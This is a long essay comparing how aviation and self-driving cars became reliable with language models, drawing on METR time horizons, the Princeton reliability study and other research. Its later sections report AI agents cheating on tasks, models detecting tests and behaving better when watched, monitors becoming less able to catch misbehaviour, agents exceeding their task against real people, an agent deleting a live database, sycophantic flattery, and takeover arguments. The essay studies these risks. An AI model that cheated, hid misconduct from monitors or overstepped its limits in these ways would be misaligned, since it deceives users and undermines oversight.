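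Survivable here means that the project survives the failure, even if people die. Airliners became safer even though crashes often killed everyone on board, because airlines kept flying and investigators could usually work out what had gone wrong. After the Comet disasters, investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. The conditions apply to any technology that people improve by using it, including language models, to the extent that users can tell when a model is wrong.

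### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long this process can take after a convincing demonstration. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In 1995, two of the university's researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of about 2,850 miles while they worked the pedals. A car with nobody at the wheel would also have to handle the remaining 2%, which came to about 50 miles.

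In 2009 Google hired about a dozen people, several of them from robot-car competitions run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Dmitri Dolgov, one of the group, told a16z, an investment firm, that the project became the company Waymo in 2016. It opened a service without human drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it was running in 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

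Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of the Google project's cars around 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close to ready. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Karpathy said each nine takes about the same amount of work, and guessed that his team at Tesla had gained two or three in five years.

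If work means miles driven, Duane's formula implies that each nine takes far more work than the one before. Each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so even at a slope of 0.6, reaching it takes 46 times as many total miles as reaching the previous one. Going from one failure every 1,000 miles to one every million would take 100,000 times the mileage. Karpathy's constant amount of work per nine is therefore possible only if engineers get far more driving for the same effort over time, or find faults without driving. Both have happened to some extent, as Waymo also tests its software on billions of simulated miles and its fleet has grown quickly. The company did not reach its first million miles without a driver until early 2023, as Waymo (2023) reported, but by the time it had reached 170 million, it was driving over four million miles every week.

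The total through June 2026 was 271 million miles. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars are already much safer than human drivers on city streets. They have a crash that injures someone about every 1.5 million miles, while human drivers would have one about every 265,000 miles. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58.

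Their advantage in ordinary injury crashes has hardly changed, though. Techyes (2023) reported that Waymo had 85% fewer of these crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles. The reduction was 82% after both 170 million and 271 million miles. At a slope of 0.3, driving 38 times as far should have cut the average crash rate by about two-thirds. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the early comparison used fewer cities and a different method, and the cars have since moved to new and sometimes harder streets. But they don't show the steady improvement that Duane's formula predicts.

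Other drivers are probably a large part of the reason, because the figures count every crash regardless of fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo has 48% fewer of these than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. A self-driving car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so these crashes resemble Jones's constant rate of failures that engineers can't correct. Waymo's record on serious crashes did improve, from 92% fewer than human drivers at 170 million miles to 95% fewer at 271 million.

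Deaths are too rare to measure well even now. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. Analysts also objected that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Self-driving cars meet the four conditions unusually well. Waymo's sensors record every collision, however slight. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers don't report 60% of crashes that damage only property. Engineers can replay the recordings to look for a cause, then send the corrected software to the whole fleet.

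A single bad failure can end a self-driving car programme before its engineers get to use what they learned. Companies tried to keep early failures survivable by putting a person behind the wheel who could take over, but this did not always work. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. In 2023 a car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

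Learning from failures in this way is also very inefficient compared with how people learn. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* noted in August 2025 that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had driven for millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow. A reader replied that it really takes a person about 15 years, counting from infancy. Either way, a teenager doesn't need to hit something to learn to avoid it. A system that needs many examples of a failure before it learns to avoid it will have the most trouble with rare failures.

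Even a known fault can be hard to fix. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Passing a bus usually causes no collision, so this failure is easier to miss than a crash. Waymo finished updating its software that November. A year later the regulator began looking into whether the fix had worked on 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

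The fix did not remove the fault immediately, but it may have made it rarer. The cars drove many more miles after the update than before it, so most incidents could have happened after the update even if the rate had fallen. Crash counts have the same problem. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

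Expanding the service can also cause new kinds of failure. After Waymo began driving on freeways, some of its cars went past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. The company recalled thousands of vehicles (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the cars' low crash rates there don't show how safe they are on freeways.

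## How far language models have come in ability and in reliability

Waymo can judge its cars by crashes per mile, but no single failure rate works for a language model, because people use it to draft letters, look up facts and write software. Researchers have therefore built many tests. Most measure capability and show very fast progress. A smaller number measure reliability, and these show slower and more uneven progress.

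More than a billion people now use language models. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). But people will try almost any free software, so paid work is a better test of what the models can do.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced such a test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

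That is a 16-fold rise in about a year, though the best agent still failed on nearly six projects in ten. The score doesn't distinguish an agent that always succeeds at the same 41% of projects from one with a 41% chance of success on every project. Clients could learn which projects to give the first agent, but they would have to check all of the second agent's work.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps the best-known record of how their capabilities have grown. It measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster.

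The current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation uses them. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. The AI agent being tested then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

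Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

In January 2026 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, where its record begins (about 3.6-fold growth a year). It had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold a year) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold a year).

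Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR had just added 73 tasks and removed 15. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, by 55%.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the figures for how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those figures could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

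The doublings may not all be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The table shows METR's estimates for recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

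| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

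### Long tasks, cheating and real work

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more. METR had also timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the intervals are also wide because the best models could already do nearly everything in the test, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

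Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert also cites METR's finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

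In November, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

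The new set also includes work that a program can't score. In one task, METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although they placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to say how fast models are improving at them.

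Agents also do worse on the work that AI companies actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

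The writer Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for this kind of work. Faisal reports that the estimates came to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam discusses the objection that the comparison may be unfair to the agents if some of the jobs were impossible. If a fifth of the jobs at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them. But people also give agents impossible or badly described jobs in practice, so the low figures may still be a fair guide to how often an agent returns finished work.

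### How far does 99% trail 50%?

A 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also spoil the result, since no agent can score 99% if errors in the test make 2% of the tasks impossible.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate the missing figure in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which is the 50% horizon $h$:

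$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the same idea as the 100-step job, with minutes in place of steps. Solving for $t$ gives the longest task at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$:

$$t_p = h \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

For an 80% success rate, $\log_2(1/0.8)$ is about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The table gives the result for other success rates, and how long each horizon would take to reach today's 50% horizon if they all doubled every 131 days.

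| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 2.7 | 1 year |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 6.1 | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 9.4 | 3.4 years |

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of nine minutes. After 90%, each additional nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) takes about 3.3 more doublings of the horizon. Each nine would therefore take about as long as the one before, much as Karpathy described for self-driving cars.

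Ord's model is too optimistic about the agents that METR has tested. It predicts that the 50% horizon will be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the ratios for the six recent models range from 4.3 to 10.3. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original estimates for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of 5.5.

A logistic curve with that ratio would make the 50% horizon nearly 300 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of about eight doublings instead of six. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute, compared with two minutes in Ord's model. Both figures come from extending a curve far beyond the range where METR has good data, so they are rough illustrations at best.

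METR looked at how GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's original horizon. The agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the rest.

Such a clean split would be very unlikely if the agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of every task. Under Ord's model, GPT-5 would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at a 90-minute task all six times, and about a 5% chance of failing a three-hour task all six times. So tasks that take humans the same time must differ greatly in how hard they are for the agent.

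Ord's model could still hold in a weaker form, in which each task has its own constant failure rate. Language models would then fail at some short but hard tasks and succeed at some long but easy ones. The average success rate would fall more gradually with task length than Ord's formula implies, and the 80% horizon would be less than a third of the 50% horizon, as it is in METR's estimates.

The split also affects what a 50% success rate means to a user. The tasks that GPT-5 always failed were beyond its ability, so better reliability would not have helped. If users could recognise the tasks that it always got right, they could give it those and do the rest themselves. But six successes in a row are weak evidence of near-perfect reliability, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will get six in a row more than half the time.

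### The Princeton study

A group at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from ability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats;
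- predictability, or whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

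Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and renamed or rearranged the data the agents received. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Their main measure of consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(2p_i - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeed. A task adds the most to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and nothing if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time overall. If one always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks, it scores 1. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its true score is only 0.04. With five attempts per task, chance would raise its measured score to about 0.23, so low measured scores somewhat overstate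 consistency.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning.

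Safety clearly improved. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service test much less often, and most violations did little harm. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But rare failures can do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Calibration also improved. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. However, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its user can't tell which answers to check. The user can tell only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of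 the newest models did worse than older ones.

Rabanser and colleagues' study covers only a small part of what agents do. In the customer-service test, a single task makes up nearly 4% of the result. They used one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another could give different results. They used a language model to check whether agents had broken the rules, and it may have made mistakes. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

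The finding that reliability has barely improved may understate progress, because the overall score leaves out safety, which is one of the clearest improvements. Rabanser and colleagues had a good reason to exclude safety, since averaging could hide a rare disaster.

### Does enough capability make reliability tests redundant?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from ability is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, but they reply that current models are far from this on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests. Two models with the same success rate can also be very different to work with if one fails at a known set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

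The formula for consistency supports a position between the two. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its true consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. At a success rate of 70%, this minimum is only 0.16, so we can infer little about consistency from success alone. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

So greater capability makes agents consistent only on jobs at which they almost always succeed. People who keep giving agents the same jobs may eventually get consistent results, but those who assign harder jobs with each new model will keep getting varied results on some of them.

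### Why METR and the Princeton group can both be right

METR's horizons measure how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that reliability lags behind ability, but they measured how much results vary on a fixed set of tasks, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

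If the 50% and 80% time horizons double together, models become more reliable at tasks of any given length. METR's estimates imply that Claude Opus 4.5 would fail about 23% of one-hour tasks, while the early version of Mythos Preview, released five months later, would fail about 9%.

Consistency across a whole benchmark can stay the same while this happens. For example, an older model might always succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, always fail at 40 and get mixed results on 20, while a newer model always succeeds at 60, always fails at 20 and gets mixed results on 20. The average success rate may have risen from 50% to 70%, but if the results on the 20 mixed tasks are as mixed as before, the consistency score will be the same. Some tasks have gone from "sometimes" to "always", and others have replaced them by going from "never" to "sometimes".

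Both models in this example have a clear set of tasks that they can do every time, and the newer one's set is larger. Models can therefore become dependable on more tasks without progress in consistency, but users who try tasks near the limit of a model's ability will find it about as unpredictable as before.

The groups also used different tests, which probably matters. Most of METR's tasks involve software with clear criteria for success, while GAIA's tasks are more open-ended and τ-bench's involve conversation. METR's intervals are also so wide that the gap between the two horizons could have changed modestly without being detected. A steady trend at 80% reliability is only indirect evidence about the trend at 99%, which nobody has measured well.

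### False answers and cheating

Many people use language models mainly to ask questions, so false answers matter more to them than failures on long tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 4.8% of the model's answers to typical ChatGPT requests contained a major factual error if the model reasoned before answering, compared with 22% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

More recent results on a specialised subject were worse. Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 14% of their answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude.

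Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

These results can't show whether factual errors have become more common since GPT-5, because the questions were different. Questions about voting rules are probably harder than most questions people ask, because the rules vary by place and change over time, but voters still need correct answers. At a 14% error rate, someone who asks three questions has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if errors are independent.

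Agents can also cheat, for example by passing a test without doing the work. This is worse for a user than an open failure, because the agent presents the job as done. The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tested agents in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
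| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary greatly, even between two models from Google. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar overall reliability. Cheating may therefore depend more on each developer's training choices than overall reliability does. If so, a company with a high rate could probably reduce it a lot.

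Even the lower rates can matter to someone who gives agents a lot of work. If Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on everyday jobs as often as it did when Gray Swan's scenarios tempted it to, a person who gave it 25 jobs a week would get about one dishonest result a week, with no obvious sign of which one it was.

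## Do the same causes of improvement act on language models?

Airliners and self-driving cars became safer because engineers learned from failures. People noticed the failures, the projects survived them, and engineers could find the cause of each one and fix it. Only some language model failures meet these four conditions. Those that do should quickly become rare, while a failure that users can't see may last through many new versions.

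### Which failures do people notice?

When a product has more than a billion users, some of them will run into even very rare faults. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in ten million conversations. A tester who held 1,000 conversations a day would wait about 27 years, on average, to see it. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week, the model will give that answer about 120 times a week.

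Somebody still has to recognise that a language model's answer is wrong. A false date in a well-written answer looks the same as a true one, whereas a failed vacuum tube stopped ENIAC and a Waymo car's sensors record every bump. Users mostly spot errors that are obvious or soon cause trouble, such as code that won't run.

Even experts usually don't follow up on a language model's answer. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision. They may have checked other answers elsewhere, but OpenAI would have learned nothing from those checks.

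Because users notice some errors more than others, fixing the errors they report also changes which kinds remain. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, 80 of them obvious and 20 plausible. Its developers remove 90% of the obvious errors, because users complain about them, but only 10% of the plausible ones. The model now makes 26 errors in 1,000 answers, and 18 of them are plausible. A user who catches only the obvious errors would have caught four in five before, but now catches fewer than one in three. If the user also checks less because the model seems better, more than the original 20 errors could get through.

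### Models that recognise a test

Developers can test a model before release instead of waiting for complaints. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warned that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and then behave better. By December OpenAI had described the same problem in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

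Cars have had this problem too. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas language models learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

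Recognising a test affects a model's conduct more than its knowledge. A model that doesn't know a date can't produce it by realising that the question is part of a test, but whether it cheats or breaks a rule may depend on whether it suspects that someone is watching. Tests of factual accuracy should therefore remain fairly informative, while good results on tests of honesty are weaker evidence than they seem. Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example, could understate how often models cheat in ordinary use.

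Monitoring agents while they work is the equivalent of measuring cars on the road. Developers often have a second language model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. This may be getting harder as well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many properties that let monitors catch an agent misbehaving were weakening in the models AISI tests, some faster than AISI had expected.

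### Can developers always try again?

Most errors by language models do little harm. A bad recipe spoils a dinner, and the developers can improve the next version of the model. Even after some alarming failures, people can learn from what went wrong. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. By October it could resume most of the work.

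Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this method will fail when it matters most. His argument concerns misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. People can switch off and retrain a weak misaligned system, but a sufficiently powerful one could stop them. It would have a reason to, because it can't achieve its goals if it is switched off or given different ones. The first such failure could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

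Developers can practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky thinks this won't prepare them well enough. A weak system has no chance of taking control, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what a stronger one would do if it had a real chance. Engineers face a milder version of this problem: a machine they debugged in cold weather may fail in the heat, but they can usually repair it afterwards.

One reply is that weaker systems will give warning. If AI improves gradually, as Paul Christiano expected, a system able to take control should come after others that try and fail, or that do similar harm on a smaller scale. The agents in AISI's test may count as an early warning. Some companies have also set thresholds meant to show when danger is getting closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models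 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Warnings only help if people see them in time and respond to the right thing. A model that recognises tests may show few warning signs. If developers retrain a model until the signs disappear, they may have removed the cause or only trained the model to hide it. Gradual progress can also be too fast for developers to respond. Suppose four doublings of the time horizon separate the first clear warning from a system that people can't control. Developers would have just over two years to respond at METR's doubling time since 2019, and one year at its doubling time since 2024.

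Christiano no longer seems reassured. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within a year and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

Developers can still correct everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving wrong voting rules, even after they have happened thousands of times. But if Yudkowsky is right about the worst failures, developers can't make those rare by correcting them after they happen. They would need some other protection, such as keeping systems too weak to take control until developers understand them much better.

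### Tracing a fault and fixing it

Software is much easier to repair than most machines. A company can correct a language model once and give the correction to every user the same day. If the new version turns out worse, the company can usually bring back the old one, which De Havilland could not do when its Comet airliners began to break up.

Faults in a language model are harder to locate than those in ENIAC, whose staff could replace a dead tube. A language model's answers depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts automatically, and the same parameters help produce answers on many unrelated subjects. In McNerney and colleagues' model of trial and error, this is a design in which changing one component affects many others. Retraining a language model to fix one fault can therefore cause another.

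An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, did this in April 2025. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them, praising absurd business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. The company said it had made several changes, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but its scores were good, and OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery.

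Users noticed the fault within days, it did limited damage, and OpenAI could undo it. But the ratings that were supposed to reveal faults in the model's answers helped cause this one, because people often like flattery and may give a thumbs-up to a pleasing answer that is false.

A new model can also be worse than its predecessor in one respect and better in another. In the same month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. It also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%, partly because it made more claims overall. Whether that is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The setback seems to have been temporary, since GPT-5 made far fewer major factual errors than o3 on typical requests.

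Developers can also fix some faults without changing the model. An agent includes a lot of ordinary software, such as search tools, calculators, and programs that check its work or block certain actions. Engineers can change these parts separately, as they can with the parts of a solar module. An agent that has to look up a voting deadline on an official website relies less on the model's memory, although the model can still misread the page.

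Safeguards against misuse have improved quickly too. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's December 2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. But the testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tried, and having to spend several hours is enough to discourage a casual user but not a determined criminal.

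### Money and computing power

If these causes of improvement work at all, they may work faster on language models than on older technologies. Developers of the leading models have far more to spend on improvement than the makers of most young technologies had, and they get more for the money each year. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to 14 months. Even 14 months is shorter than the nearly two years that computer chips take to become twice as good, by Singh and colleagues' estimate.

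Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models had also grown four- to fivefold a year. An eight-month halving time makes each unit of computing power about 2.8 times as useful after a year. Together, these trends are equivalent to raising computing power 11- to 14-fold a year with no change in methods.

In McNerney and colleagues' model, progress depends on the number of attempts. Money and computing power make many attempts possible, but they help much less when nobody can tell whether an attempt succeeded. A developer can run a million programming exercises overnight and score them automatically, but finding out whether a language model gives sound advice on a divorce takes a lawyer's time and perhaps several years.

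### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike aeroplanes, language models can also help developers to design their successors. Developers use a model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, which helps them build a better model sooner. The better model then helps them even more.

The best evidence on how strong this loop has become is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

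From this, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$. The result surprised the group, whose most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier had given under a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

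The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps. First, a model's capability depends both on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the methods. Suppose that each year computing power contributes an amount $c$ to progress and better methods contribute $s$. If $c$ stays the same, doubling the total requires methods to improve $x$ times as fast, where

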